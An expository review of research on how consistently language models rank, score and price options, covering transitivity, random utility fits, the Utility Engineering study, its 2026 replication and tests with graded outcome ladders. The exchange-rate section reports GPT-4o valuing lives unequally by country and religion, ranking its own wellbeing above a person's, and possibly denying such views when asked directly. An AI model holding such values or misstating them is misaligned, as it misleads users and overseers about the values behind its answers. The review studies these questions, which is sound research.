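# Consistency of the rankings and prices that language models state for options

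## What it means for preferences to be consistent

Researchers and companies ask language models to choose between options, rank them, score them and price them. Software that acts on the answers is usually built on the assumption that they are consistent. Two questions can be enough to show that they are not. For example, a small business might use a model to sort its sales leads. Lead A has an 80% chance of becoming a $300 job, and lead B has a 20% chance of becoming a $1,400 job. The owner asks which lead to call first, and the model recommends A. In a separate session, the owner asks what each lead would be worth to a buyer, and the model puts the higher price on B. Either answer is sensible on its own, since B is worth more on average ($280 against $240) but a cautious business may well want the likelier job. Together, the answers put the leads in opposite orders, so the owner still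 does not know which is better.

The answers in this case may be consistent after all. "Call first" may bring in urgency, because a customer with a small job may not wait, and then the two questions are about different things. A test of consistency depends on its questions being about the same preference.

### Four ways of asking

An elicitation format is a way of asking for a preference. Nearly all the experiments use a choice, a ranking, a score or a price.

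In a choice, the model picks one option from the choice set, which is all the options in that question. *PriceBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that make bookings, presents two or three offers in neutral prose and takes a single letter as the answer. Many studies use a forced choice, which allows no tie and no refusal. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, force models to say which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people to sacrifice in moral dilemmas about a runaway car. Forcing an answer makes the data simpler, but an indifferent model must still pick an option, and researchers can mistake that pick for a preference if they ask only once.

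A ranking puts all the options in order. The model can write the list itself, or a researcher can assemble one from many pairwise choices. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a ranking of 16 values built entirely from questions about which of two values is more important to uphold. It compares this stated ranking with the values a model favours when choosing actions in 3,000 concrete dilemmas.

A score is a number on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 10. Scores are hard to compare with the other formats because we can't infer from scores of 8 and 7 how often the model would choose the higher-scoring option.

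Prices can be inconsistent in more ways than choices can, because they also measure the size of a preference in money. A model's answers to two questions may both rank room B above room A but differ by $100 on how much more B is worth. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, give a model a description of a customer and ask for that customer's willingness to pay, the highest price at which the customer would still buy a given flight, apartment or hotel room. They also ask how much the price of one offer would have to change for the customer to be indifferent between it and another.

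### Each answer is one draw

A model answers by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and software then picks a token at random according to those probabilities. For a one-letter answer, the model might give A a probability of 60% and B 40%. The user sees only one letter and may get the other by asking again.

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the software draws a token. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature T, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they sum to one. At a temperature of 1, the split stays at 60 to 40. At 0.5 it becomes 69 to 31, and at 2 it becomes 55 to 45. At zero, the software always picks the more likely token, which engineers call greedy decoding.

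Even at temperature zero, a model's answers vary a little. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' film preferences, reports that eight models repeated their own choices between 95.9% and 100% of the time at that setting, and that only three repeated every choice. Greedy decoding also hides how strong a preference is, because a model that gives A a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99% both answer A. To measure that strength, an experimenter has to draw many answers at a higher temperature, or change something about the question and see whether the answer changes.

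Ford and colleagues asked each question in a separate session, with a prompt that contained the customer's description and the relevant options but nothing from earlier questions. The model therefore could not recall choosing lead A and adjust its price to match, as a person could. Any agreement between its answers has to come from its training and from what the prompts have in common. Answers within a long conversation might be more or less consistent than answers to isolated questions, and results from isolated questions do not show which.

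### The requirements

Since a model's answers vary from one sample to the next, "the model prefers A to B" has to mean that it picks A more than half the time. The consistency requirements are rules about the probabilities of picking one option over another.

Transitivity is the rule that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If a model breaks this rule, its preferences form a cycle, and no ranking can represent them. For choice probabilities, the rule has a weak and a strong version. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A wins at least half the time against B, and B wins at least half the time against C, then A wins at least half the time against C. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A's win rate against C to be at least as high as the larger of the other two rates. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006), a review of research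 on human choice, cites an experiment with three gambles in which A beat B 59% of the time, B beat C 72% of the time and A beat C only 51% of the time. These results satisfy the weak rule but violate the strong one, which requires A to beat C at least 72% of the time.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the rule that the relative preference between two options does not depend on which other options are available. In the usual counterexample, a commuter takes the blue bus on 60% of days and the car on 40%, and the city then adds a red bus that differs only in colour. The strict form of the rule, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, keeps the ratio between blue bus and car at 60 to 40. If the two buses are equally attractive, it predicts 37.5% for each bus and 25% for the car. It would be far more natural for the commuter to keep driving on 40% of days and take each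 bus on 30%. The commuter then chooses the car more often than the blue bus, which reverses the original order. Rieskamp and colleagues accept that violations of this kind seem reasonable.

Regularity means that adding an option never raises another option's share. The commuter's choices satisfy it, since adding the red bus leaves the car at 40% and lowers the blue bus's share. If the car's share rose to 45% after the red bus arrived, the choices would violate regularity. Regularity is a separate requirement from independence, at least when independence concerns only the order of the options. If adding a third option changed shares of 60% and 40% to 65%, 30% and 5%, the original two would keep their order, but regularity would fail because the first option's share rose. A context effect is any change in the preference between two options that comes from the other options in the choice set.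 A decoy is an option that the model rarely picks but that shifts choices between the others.

The remaining requirements concern how the question is asked. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Slovic divides them into procedure invariance and description invariance. Procedure invariance requires different ways of asking for a preference to give the same ranking. Description invariance requires the ranking to stay the same when the options are described in equivalent ways. For a language model, this means that rewording the question or listing the options in a different order should not change the ranking.

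The model's answers about the sales leads violate procedure invariance. If a price is accurate, the lead and that sum of money are equally good. More money is better than less, so the higher price for B implies that B is better than A, but the recommendation to call A first implies that A is better. Choosing one option while putting a higher price on the other is called a preference reversal.

### Utilities and the Bradley–Terry formula

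The random utility model is a simple explanation for why a language model's answers vary but mostly follow one order. Each option has a fixed utility, a number that is higher for options the language model chooses more often. In each choice, random noise is added to the utilities, and the language model picks the option with the highest total. Two options therefore switch order often when their utilities are close, and rarely when they are far apart.

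Most studies of pairwise choices use the Bradley–Terry model or a close relative. It makes the probability of choosing A over B a logistic function of the difference between their utilities, u(A) and u(B):

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[u(A) − u(B)]))

Here e is the constant, about 2.718. If A's utility is 1 higher than B's, the model chooses A 73% of the time, because e to the power −1 is 0.368 and 1 divided by 1.368 is 0.73. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gaps matter, so adding 10 to every utility doesn't change these percentages. Elo ratings, which are used in chess and in *Mind the Gap*, follow the same formula on another scale, where a utility gap of 1 is about 174 points.

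The formula makes testable predictions. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each utility gap is 1, so the gap between A and C is 2 and A should beat C 88% of the time. With more than two options, A's share of the choices is e^u(A) divided by the sum of e^u over all the options. The ratio of A's share to B's depends only on u(A) and u(B), so the Bradley–Terry model implies independence of irrelevant alternatives in its strict form.

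Other random utility models do not imply independence. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the noise on one option is unrelated to the noise on another. This is false for the two buses, because whatever puts the commuter off the blue bus on a rainy morning also puts them off the red one. A model in which the two buses share noise can reproduce the 40, 30 and 30. A violation of independence therefore counts against the Bradley–Terry model, but the commuter could still have fixed utilities.

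A violation of regularity is more serious. Any draw that puts A ahead of both B and C also puts A ahead of B alone, so adding C can lower A's share but cannot raise it, whatever the noise distribution. If A's share does rise, C's presence has changed the utilities or the noise, and no random utility model that keeps both fixed can account for the choices.

Chawla and colleagues use "random utility model" only for models with independent noise, where strong stochastic transitivity always holds. Rieskamp and colleagues also use it for models in which options share noise.

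### Noise and systematic disagreement

Random variation alone can make a consistent chooser look inconsistent. Suppose a model follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, with A's utility 1 above B's and B's 1 above C's. If an experimenter asks about each of the three pairs once, the answers form a cycle about 13% of the time. If the three utilities are equal, this happens 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. A few cycles in single answers are therefore no evidence against a stable ranking. If the experimenter asked about each pair a hundred times in the unequal case, the majority choices would be very unlikely to form a cycle.

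Human choices are noisy as well. In the experiments that Rieskamp and colleagues review, people who chose twice between the same two gambles changed their choice about 25% of the time when the gambles had roughly equal average payoffs.

More calls do not remove systematic disagreement. Ford and colleagues write each price answer as the sum of the price that the best single set of utilities would imply, a persistent discrepancy specific to the question, and a random error that averages zero. Suppose single answers have a standard deviation of $30. The average of 15 calls, the number they make per question, then has a standard error of about $8, and 1,500 calls would bring that below $1. But if two hotel rooms differ by $100 when priced separately and by $140 when compared directly, no number of calls will close the $40 gap. Repeating the questions can show that the gap is real, but not which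 of the two answers is wrong.

Position bias, a tendency to favour the option in a certain position, is a systematic effect of this kind. Experimenters usually deal with it by asking in both orders. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), for instance, uses 20 forced choices per pair, ten in each order, and pools them into one win rate. Pooling cancels a simple position bias but also hides it. A model that always takes the first option has a pooled win rate of 50%, the same as a model that chooses at random, and only separate win rates for each order would show the difference. The distinction also matters for rankings, since *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), a comparison of 20 models, reports that those with strong position biases were more likely to have intransitive preferences.

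### Which model, and at what setting

The model in these experiments may be a base model or an assistant. A base model is trained only to predict text. Given a question about two hotel rooms, it continues the page, and its choice of A reflects how often such a page would continue with A. Post-training then turns a base model into an assistant. It often uses comparisons in which people or other models have marked the better of two answers, so it can change what the assistant chooses as well as how it writes. Either stage could cause inconsistency. Chawla and colleagues point out that the text comes from millions of authors with incompatible values, and that the comparisons pool the judgments of many annotators.

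Many current assistants also have a reasoning setting, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. At a higher setting, the model typically samples more words before its answer. Each sampled word changes the probabilities of the next, so two runs on the same question can follow different reasoning and end with different letters. Providers may change several things at once between low and high settings, so a difference in results shows that the setting matters but not why.

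### Agreement, accuracy and having preferences

A model's answers can be consistent with one another and still be wrong about the person it answers for. For example, a model could consistently price flights by speed alone for a traveller who cares only about cost. Ford and colleagues state that they test internal coherence and use no human data. However, if the traveller's own preferences fit a single set of dollar values and the model's answers fit no such set, at least one of those answers must be wrong about the traveller.

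Chawla and colleagues set aside the question of whether a model has preferences in any deeper sense. They explain in a footnote that by "preferences" they mean only that a model behaves as if it were following an ordering, and that they make no claim about what goes on inside it. The literature on consistency uses "preference" in this modest sense throughout, and the experiments on language models mainly test whether answers agree with one another.

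Inconsistent answers would not settle the deeper question, because people give them too. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, found that people respect invariance when they can easily see that it applies, but often violate it otherwise. Slovic concluded that people often construct their preferences while answering instead of reporting ones they already had.

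## Fitting one ranking to many pairwise choices

In *Utility Engineering* (February 2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked whether a single set of utilities could account for thousands of a language model's choices. They tested 23 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2 and Llama 3.1 405B. They found that one set of utilities predicted most of the choices, and more accurately for more capable models. They concluded that AI systems had developed value systems of their own. Later researchers have reproduced the fit on newer models but dispute the conclusion.

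### From outcomes to win rates

The options are 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some are addressed to the model, such as "You receive a kayak" and "You become a fry cook at McDonald's". Others describe events in the wider world, such as the discovery of a new species in the Amazon or an asteroid strike. Each question shows two outcomes, labelled A and B, and asks which implied state of the world the model would prefer. The prompt tells the model to respond with only one of the two letters, which makes it a forced choice.

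Mazeika and colleagues ask about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, at a temperature of 1, and pool the answers into one win rate.

A list of 500 outcomes contains 124,750 pairs, which is too many to ask about, so the researchers use about 9,000, or 7%. They begin with a random selection in which every outcome appears equally often and fit provisional utilities to the answers. They then add pairs whose provisional utilities are close and whose outcomes have had few comparisons so far, fit again, and repeat. They favor close pairs because a choice between $500,000 and $10 would teach them almost nothing. With a shorter list, a researcher can ask about every pair. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) covers all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios, with ten queries for each.

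Pooling the two orders has a large effect on the fit. When the choice was between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered A in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues infer that when the format allows no tie, a model expresses indifference by always giving the same letter. If so, the pooled win rate of 50% correctly represents that indifference. They also found that pooling made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. The car example supports their reading for that pair, but the better predictions are weaker evidence, since pooling would also help if position bias were just an error that cancels out.

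### From win rates to utilities

The next step is to find utilities that reproduce the win rates. Mazeika and colleagues use a Thurstonian model, a random utility model that differs from the Bradley–Terry model mainly in the shape of its noise. Each outcome has a mean μ, which is its utility, and a variance σ², which measures how much noise it carries. The noise follows a normal distribution and is independent between outcomes, so the probability of choosing A over B is

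P(A over B) = Φ( [μ(A) − μ(B)] / √[σ²(A) + σ²(B)] )

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. It is 50% at z = 0, 84% at z = 1 and 98% at z = 2. An outcome with a large variance has win rates closer to 50% against every other outcome on the list.

Suppose a model chooses a horse over a kayak 70% of the time, the kayak over a coffee mug 80% of the time, and the horse over the mug 85% of the time. If every variance is 0.5, the denominator is 1, and each win rate converts directly into a utility gap. The gaps are 0.52 for horse and kayak, 0.84 for kayak and mug, and 1.04 for horse and mug. But the first two add up to about 1.37, which would have the horse beating the mug 91% of the time. No three utilities match all three win rates, so the fit has to compromise. A simple way is to spread the excess of 0.33 equally over the three gaps:

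| Pair | Observed win rate | Gap it implies | Fitted gap | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse over kayak | 70% | 0.52 | 0.41 | 66% |
| Kayak over mug | 80% | 0.84 | 0.73 | 77% |
| Horse over mug | 85% | 1.04 | 1.15 | 87% |

Centring the utilities on zero gives 0.52 for the horse, 0.11 for the kayak and −0.63 for the mug. For a long list, software fits the utilities by adjusting them in small steps until the predicted win rates are as close as possible to the observed ones.

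Separate variances make the fit more flexible. If the kayak's variance is 0.15 and the other two are 1, the formula reproduces 70%, 80% and 85% exactly. This perfect fit is not evidence of a stable ranking, because with three outcomes the software can adjust six numbers to match only three win rates. With 500 outcomes there are 1,000 numbers to adjust and about 9,000 win rates, so a good fit is no longer guaranteed. Some researchers still use the simpler version. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fixes every variance at 1 when it applies the method to a list of 500 concepts.

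Even with separate variances, the model cannot represent a cycle, because A beats B more than half the time only if A's mean is higher. But it can represent some violations of strong stochastic transitivity. Chawla and colleagues found that no single ranking explains the violations they observed, but they assume that the noise has the same distribution for every option.

The main test uses pairs that the researchers kept out of the fit. For each pair, they check whether the model more often chose the outcome with the higher fitted utility. The held-out accuracy is the share of pairs for which it did. This accuracy measures only the direction of the preference, so if the formula predicts a win rate of 51% and the observed rate is 99%, the prediction still counts as correct.

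### Decisiveness, cycles and fit in larger models

Mazeika and colleagues report that models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, are more decisive, that their choices contain fewer cycles, and that a single set of utilities fits those choices better.

The version that Mazeika and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference later in 2025 adds figures for GPT-4o and for a simulated chooser that picks A or B at random. Decisiveness, the average share of answers that go to the more popular outcome in a pair, was 90.3% for GPT-4o and 58.7% for the random chooser. The random figure is above 50% because 20 random choices rarely split evenly. Held-out accuracy was 92.0% for GPT-4o and 50.3% for the random chooser. Across models, the correlation between held-out accuracy and MMLU score was 0.756.

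To test transitivity, the researchers drew random sets of three outcomes and estimated how often the preferences formed a cycle. They report that the rate fell below 1% for the largest models. GPT-4o's rate seems to be above 1%. The conference version gives the logarithm of that rate as −1.61, which means about 2.5% if the logarithm is base ten and more if it is natural.

A low cycle rate among random triples is also fairly easy to get. Three outcomes drawn from a list that runs from coffee mugs to asteroid strikes usually have very different utilities, so noise seldom reverses the choice between any two of them. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* uses a harder test by drawing triples of neighbours in the fitted ranking, where the choices are close.

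The three trends are not independent either. If a model is nearly indifferent between two outcomes, the majority of its 20 answers is partly due to chance, which no set of utilities can predict. A more decisive model has fewer such pairs, so its held-out accuracy can rise even if its underlying order is no more consistent than a smaller model's. But decisiveness alone would not produce 92% accuracy. A model could answer every pair with full confidence and still have no overall order, and then the fitted utilities would do little better than chance on new pairs.

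### Exchange rates between outcomes

The most widely discussed numbers in *Utility Engineering* are exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to one life in another. Mazeika and colleagues derive them from fitted utilities. They write outcomes with different quantities of the same good, such as lives saved in a given country, and fit the utilities as before. For each good X, they then draw a curve through the utilities of the different quantities N:

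U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

Because utility is logarithmic in quantity, doubling the quantity always adds the same utility, whether from 1 life to 2 or from 500 to 1,000. The slope a_X measures how strongly utility depends on the quantity, and b_X is the utility of a single unit. The researchers leave out any good that the curve fits poorly.

Mazeika and colleagues find an exchange rate by setting two utility curves equal and solving for the quantity. Suppose the slope is 0.5 for both Japan and the United States, and one life saved in Japan has a utility 1.15 higher than one saved in the United States. If N American lives match one Japanese life, then 0.5 ln(N) = 1.15, so ln(N) is 2.3 and N is about 10. That is roughly the rate they report for GPT-4o. They also report a rate of about ten Christian lives to one atheist life, and find that GPT-4o values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class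 American. They note that the model may deny valuing some people's lives above others' if someone asks it directly.

These rates are much less precise than the utilities behind them, because solving for N turns a difference in utility into an exponent. In the example, a gap of 0.9 instead of 1.15 would give a rate of 6 to 1, and a gap of 1.4 would give 16 to 1. If the two slopes differ, the rate also changes with the quantity, so there is no single rate. The evidence for which option the model values more is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact rate.

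A model's choices may also depend on assumptions that the prompt does not fix. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a model that believes cancer has already been cured may assign a low utility to the observation that it has been. Similarly, a preference for saving people in one country could partly reflect an assumption about whether they would get treatment anyway.

### The fit on models from 2026

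Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure on seven newer models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They used four domains instead of one mixed list, with 136 to 168 outcomes in each. Three domains concern saving lives, grouped by religion, animal species or country, and the fourth consists of political policies. They fitted separate utilities for each model in each domain and left 5% of the pairs out of the fit.

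Mean held-out accuracy was 0.944, and the 28 results ranged from 0.889 to 1.000. The domain averages were 0.986 for religions, 0.937 for animals, 0.934 for countries and 0.921 for policies.

Choices in the three life-saving domains are easier to predict because the outcomes differ in number as well as in kind. Each model's three highest-ranked religion outcomes all save 1,000 people, and its three lowest-ranked all save one. A model that only preferred to save more people would be predictable on many of these pairs. Zhou and Ackerman treat the effect of numbers as a check on the method. Within a single religion, species or country, the rank correlation between the number saved and the fitted utility averages a nearly perfect 0.9998. The policies have no such numbers, so their 0.921, which is still high, is more informative.

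The researchers also lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, which hides how strong a preference is. The fit then recovers the order of the outcomes well but has less information about the size of the gaps between them.

The replication confirms that the fit carries over to newer models, but it provides little evidence about the trend with scale. The models' averages all lie between 0.934 and 0.956, including 0.936 for Qwen3.5 9B, a small model with about nine billion parameters. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models of 2026, because of the cost.

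The unintended preferences also reappeared. Outcomes that save people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia or Sudan rank near the top for several models, while many of the lowest-ranked outcomes save people in Russia, Saudi Arabia and some rich European countries. An assumption about who would otherwise go without treatment could explain part of this pattern, but not why GPT-4o ranked Japan above the United States.

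### Offering a preferred outcome as an incentive

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether language models work harder to bring about the outcomes they choose. They gave each model a writing task and described it as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's text won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's fitted ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. The two versions were otherwise identical.

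The tasks were persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese into English. Three other language models judged each pair of texts without seeing the promised outcome. They read every pair in both orders, and the majority decided. With 75 comparisons for each combination of model, task and domain, there were 8,400 pairs of texts. More than half were ties, which the researchers left out of the win rates.

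The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Larger differences in utility did not reliably help either. The interval leaves room for a small effect, but not for one like those that other changes to the prompt produced:

| Comparison | Share of wins for the first text |
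|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a special effort against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the models were already doing their best, in which case no incentive could improve their writing. Post-training rewards good answers, so a model might write as well as it can whatever is at stake. The baseline prompt promised funding for a healthcare programme at a children's hospital. Adding an instruction to make a special effort improved on that baseline in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the models had room to do better. Yet texts written for highly preferred outcomes won only 48.6% of comparisons against the same baseline. A ceiling on ability therefore cannot explain the lack of improvement for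 essays, abstracts and incident reports. It is a more plausible explanation for translation, where even texts written with the effort instruction won only 61.8% of comparisons.

Perhaps the models did not believe in the sponsor, or ignored the sentence about funding. But they wrote worse when a nearly identical competition prompt described a harmful outcome. Refusal training may be enough to explain this effect, since the researchers picked causes that post-training had probably taught the models to avoid. The effect shows that a stated consequence can change the work, but not that a model responds to a promise of something good. Letting the models reason first made no difference on the essay task, where the researchers tried it.

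The preferred and less preferred outcomes also differ less than those labels suggest. In three of the four domains, the less preferred outcome still saves a life, so the comparison is often between a very good result and a modestly good one. The researchers also made a stronger comparison, with a competition that had no stated outcome, and even a promise to save 1,000 people did not produce better writing than that competition did.

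Zhou and Ackerman conclude that choices between outcomes should not count as evidence of desires that motivate a model. Their experiment supports this for the effort a model puts into writing tasks, but it does not test whether a model would act on its ranking when making a decision, such as which of two charities to recommend.

### What a good fit proves

A high held-out accuracy shows that a model's choices from a given list mostly follow one order. The fitted utilities predict the model's choices on pairs left out of the fit, which would be impossible if its answers were random. The 2026 replication suggests that this finding is not limited to older models.

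The accuracy is weaker evidence about any particular part of the list. If the held-out pairs are typical, an accuracy of 92% would leave about 10,000 of the 124,750 pairs wrong, and those errors may not be scattered at random. For example, ten graded variants of the same outcome form only 45 pairs, so a model could order them inconsistently with little effect on the overall accuracy. A good fit also does not rule out that the answers come from a mixture of several similar rankings.

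The method also shows the model only two outcomes at a time. The fitted utilities imply what the model should choose from three or more, but pairwise answers cannot show whether adding a third option changes the preference between the first two. The method therefore does not test independence of irrelevant alternatives or regularity.

Fitted utilities can't be read directly as prices, because they have no natural unit. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted win rates unchanged. A researcher can infer prices by including sums of money among the options, as with the car that GPT-4o treated as roughly equal to $3,000. But if someone asked GPT-4o directly what the car was worth, it might name a different sum. Its answers would then violate procedure invariance, even though the utilities fit its choices well.

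Mazeika and colleagues also tested the fitted utilities beyond the original pairs. They added gambles to the list, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and compared each gamble's fitted utility with the average utility of its possible results. The two were closer in more capable models. They also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and checked whether the answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models gave that option in more than 60% of cases. This is some evidence that a ranking carries over to another way of asking, but the open answers still often differed from the top-ranked option.

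They also found evidence of the utilities inside the models. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts something from a model's internal activity. In larger models, a probe given only the activity for one outcome at a time could predict choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did, while in small models its predictions were close to chance. This fits the idea that larger models represent something like a value for each outcome before comparing it with another. It does not show that the model uses that value to choose, because a probe can detect information that has no effect on the answer.

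Even when a model does use a ranking, that ranking may depend on the prompt as much as on the model. Mazeika and colleagues told a model to be various American politicians and fitted utilities to the answers it gave as each one. The utilities for Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with those for Donald Trump. One model can therefore produce very different rankings depending on whom it is told to be. Without such an instruction, its ranking may be that of the assistant character it learned in post-training, and further training can change that ranking too.

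## Cycles in rankings and their possible causes

A single set of utilities can predict more than 90% of a model's choices from a mixed list without revealing contradictions in its choices between similar options. Several groups of researchers have looked for cycles, and all found some, but in very different numbers. The cause is less clear. A model might have one ranking and answer noisily, it might switch between several rankings, or it might judge an option differently depending on the option it is compared with.

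### Seven versions of one outcome

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar took outcomes from the list that Mazeika and colleagues used and varied one property of each to make a seven-step scale. Step 4 is the original outcome, steps 1 to 3 are worse, and steps 5 to 7 are better. The slides show the scale for "A human is happy for ten minutes". The person feels a faint flicker of contentment at step 1, mild happiness at step 3, and more intense happiness than ever before at step 7.

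Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the new steps, and people flagged 35 ladders for revision. A ladder then stayed in the experiment only if GPT-5.5 picked the better of two steps at least 95% of the time, put all seven steps in the intended order when shown them together, and gave no strong evidence that the steps changed something besides the chosen property. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed.

Each model then made 20 forced choices between each step and each of the same 30 fixed outcomes. The win rates of a ladder's seven steps against one fixed outcome form a curve, and each model has 3,000 curves. A model that prefers more happiness to less should never choose the ladder option less often after that option improves.

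A dip in the curve can complete a cycle. Suppose a model always picks step 4 over step 3. Against saving an alligator from death, it picks step 3 in 60% of trials but step 4 in 40%. It then prefers step 4 to step 3, step 3 to saving the alligator, and saving the alligator to step 4. A dip that stays on one side of 50%, such as from 90% to 80%, produces no cycle in the majority choices. It still violates strong stochastic transitivity, which requires an option that beats step 3 to do at least as well as step 3 against everything else.

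GLM-4.5 Hybrid, an open-weight model, produced two dips when the happiness ladder was compared with the alligator, one from step 3 to step 4 and one from step 6 to step 7. Wording may partly explain the first dip, because the original sentence at step 4 is much shorter than its neighbours and mentions no degree of happiness. The second dip is harder to explain this way, because the sentences at steps 6 and 7 are both long and explicit.

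Across the models, 97.3% of choices between two steps of the same ladder agreed with the intended order. But only 59.5% of the curves against fixed outcomes met the researchers' test of strict monotonicity, which is that the curve never falls. Opus 4.6 with reasoning on scored highest on this test, at 80.1%, and GPT-5.4 Nano with reasoning off scored lowest among the assistants, at 25.3%. GLM-4.5's base model scored 10.1%, but that figure is not strictly comparable because the researchers calculated it from token probabilities.

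The 97.3% shows that the models mostly accept the order of the steps, so when a curve dips, a model is usually contradicting its own direct comparisons and not just an order that the researchers imposed. But models made at least one mistake on 683 of the 1,500 ladder tests, so some dips may involve two steps that the model did not order as intended.

### Whether the dips are noise

Strict monotonicity is a harsh test, since one small dip makes a curve fail. Suppose a model's true win rates at two neighbouring steps are 60% and 65%. With 20 independent draws for each, the better step would show the lower win rate about 30% of the time. A curve has six such steps, so a consistent but noisy model could fail often.

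The actual noise was probably much smaller than that. The researchers ran every trial at temperature 0 and report that most win rates were close to 0% or 100%. Answers can still vary somewhat from run to run when reasoning is on.

Ajayi and colleagues also used three gentler measures:

- They found the steadily rising or falling curve closest to each set of seven win rates. On average, it accounted for 93% of the variation.
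- A trend test on the individual trials, which looks for a rise across the steps, found a reliable one in 77.2% of the curves.
- They predicted choices on pairs left out of the fit from the step number and the identity of the fixed outcome. A trial in which the model chose the ladder option received a higher predicted probability than one in which it did not 91.8% of the time, against 66.4% when they shuffled the step numbers.

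These results answer the objection that the steps meant nothing to the models. They don't settle the question of noise, because a rising curve with a few random dips would also do well on all three. The paper describes a more direct check for noise, which redraws each step's answers 2,000 times and counts how often the redrawn curve never falls, but its results tables don't include that check.

The researchers argue that the dips are not just noise, because noise would spread failures evenly across subjects. With reasoning off, 68% of curves about life and species passed, but only 38% of those about personal freedom did. However, a noisy chooser with fixed utilities would also produce uneven failures, since it reverses close choices far more often than easy ones. The comparison also uses few ladders, four for life and species and three for personal freedom.

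Flat curves, by contrast, can raise a model's score. A model that always saves the alligator, however happy the human becomes, has a win rate of 0% at every step and passes. Its choices are consistent, but this is an easy way to pass. Opus 4.6 has the highest monotonicity score, but it also has the smallest share of curves with a reliable upward trend (58.0% with reasoning on), and its average curve is nearly flat. Some of its lead may come from ranking the fixed outcome above or below every step of the ladder.

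So 59.5% is a rough figure. Noise probably did not produce most of the dips, because the temperature was low, but the share that would remain with more careful sampling is unknown.

### What reasoning changes

Six of the models ran with reasoning both off and on:

| Model | Curves that never fall, reasoning off | Reasoning on | Curves with a reliable rise, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
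| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Within the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning added 32.9 percentage points for Nano, 20.2 for Mini and 17.3 for the full-size model. Other models gained little, and GLM-4.5 Hybrid got worse. The researchers also changed the prompt for the reasoning versions, telling them to take their time and reason through the question, so the figures combine the effects of the setting and the instruction.

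The last two columns show that the share of curves with a reliable rise fell for every model. This suggests one way reasoning could raise the score. It may lead models to apply general rules, such as that saving a life comes before improving a mood, which would make more of their curves flat.

Size did not help in the same way. Mini did better than the full-size GPT-5.4 at both settings, and Nano with reasoning did better than the full-size model without it. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model with no reasoning setting, scored 60.0%, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning. This is evidence against Mazeika and colleagues' claim that preferences become more coherent as models become more capable, at least for close variants of one outcome. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, might make preferences more consistent, but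 they did not test this. The GPT-5.4 models date from March 2026, and stronger models released since may behave differently.

Reasoning has also improved consistency in choices between gambles. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested models against the four axioms that von Neumann and Morgenstern set out for choices under risk. Among these, completeness requires the chooser to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Transitivity requires a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Continuity requires that, if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is as good as B.

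The fourth axiom is also called independence, but it differs from independence of irrelevant alternatives because it does not involve adding options to the choice set. It requires someone who prefers $50 to a concert ticket to also prefer a 10% chance of the $50 to a 10% chance of the ticket, as long as the other 90% brings the same result in both gambles. Someone who satisfies all four axioms behaves as if maximising average utility.

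Tak and colleagues scored each model by the share of its decisions that satisfied the axioms. Reasoning raised the score across model families and sizes. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) summarises their study as finding that violations were widespread and that extra reasoning substantially reduced them.

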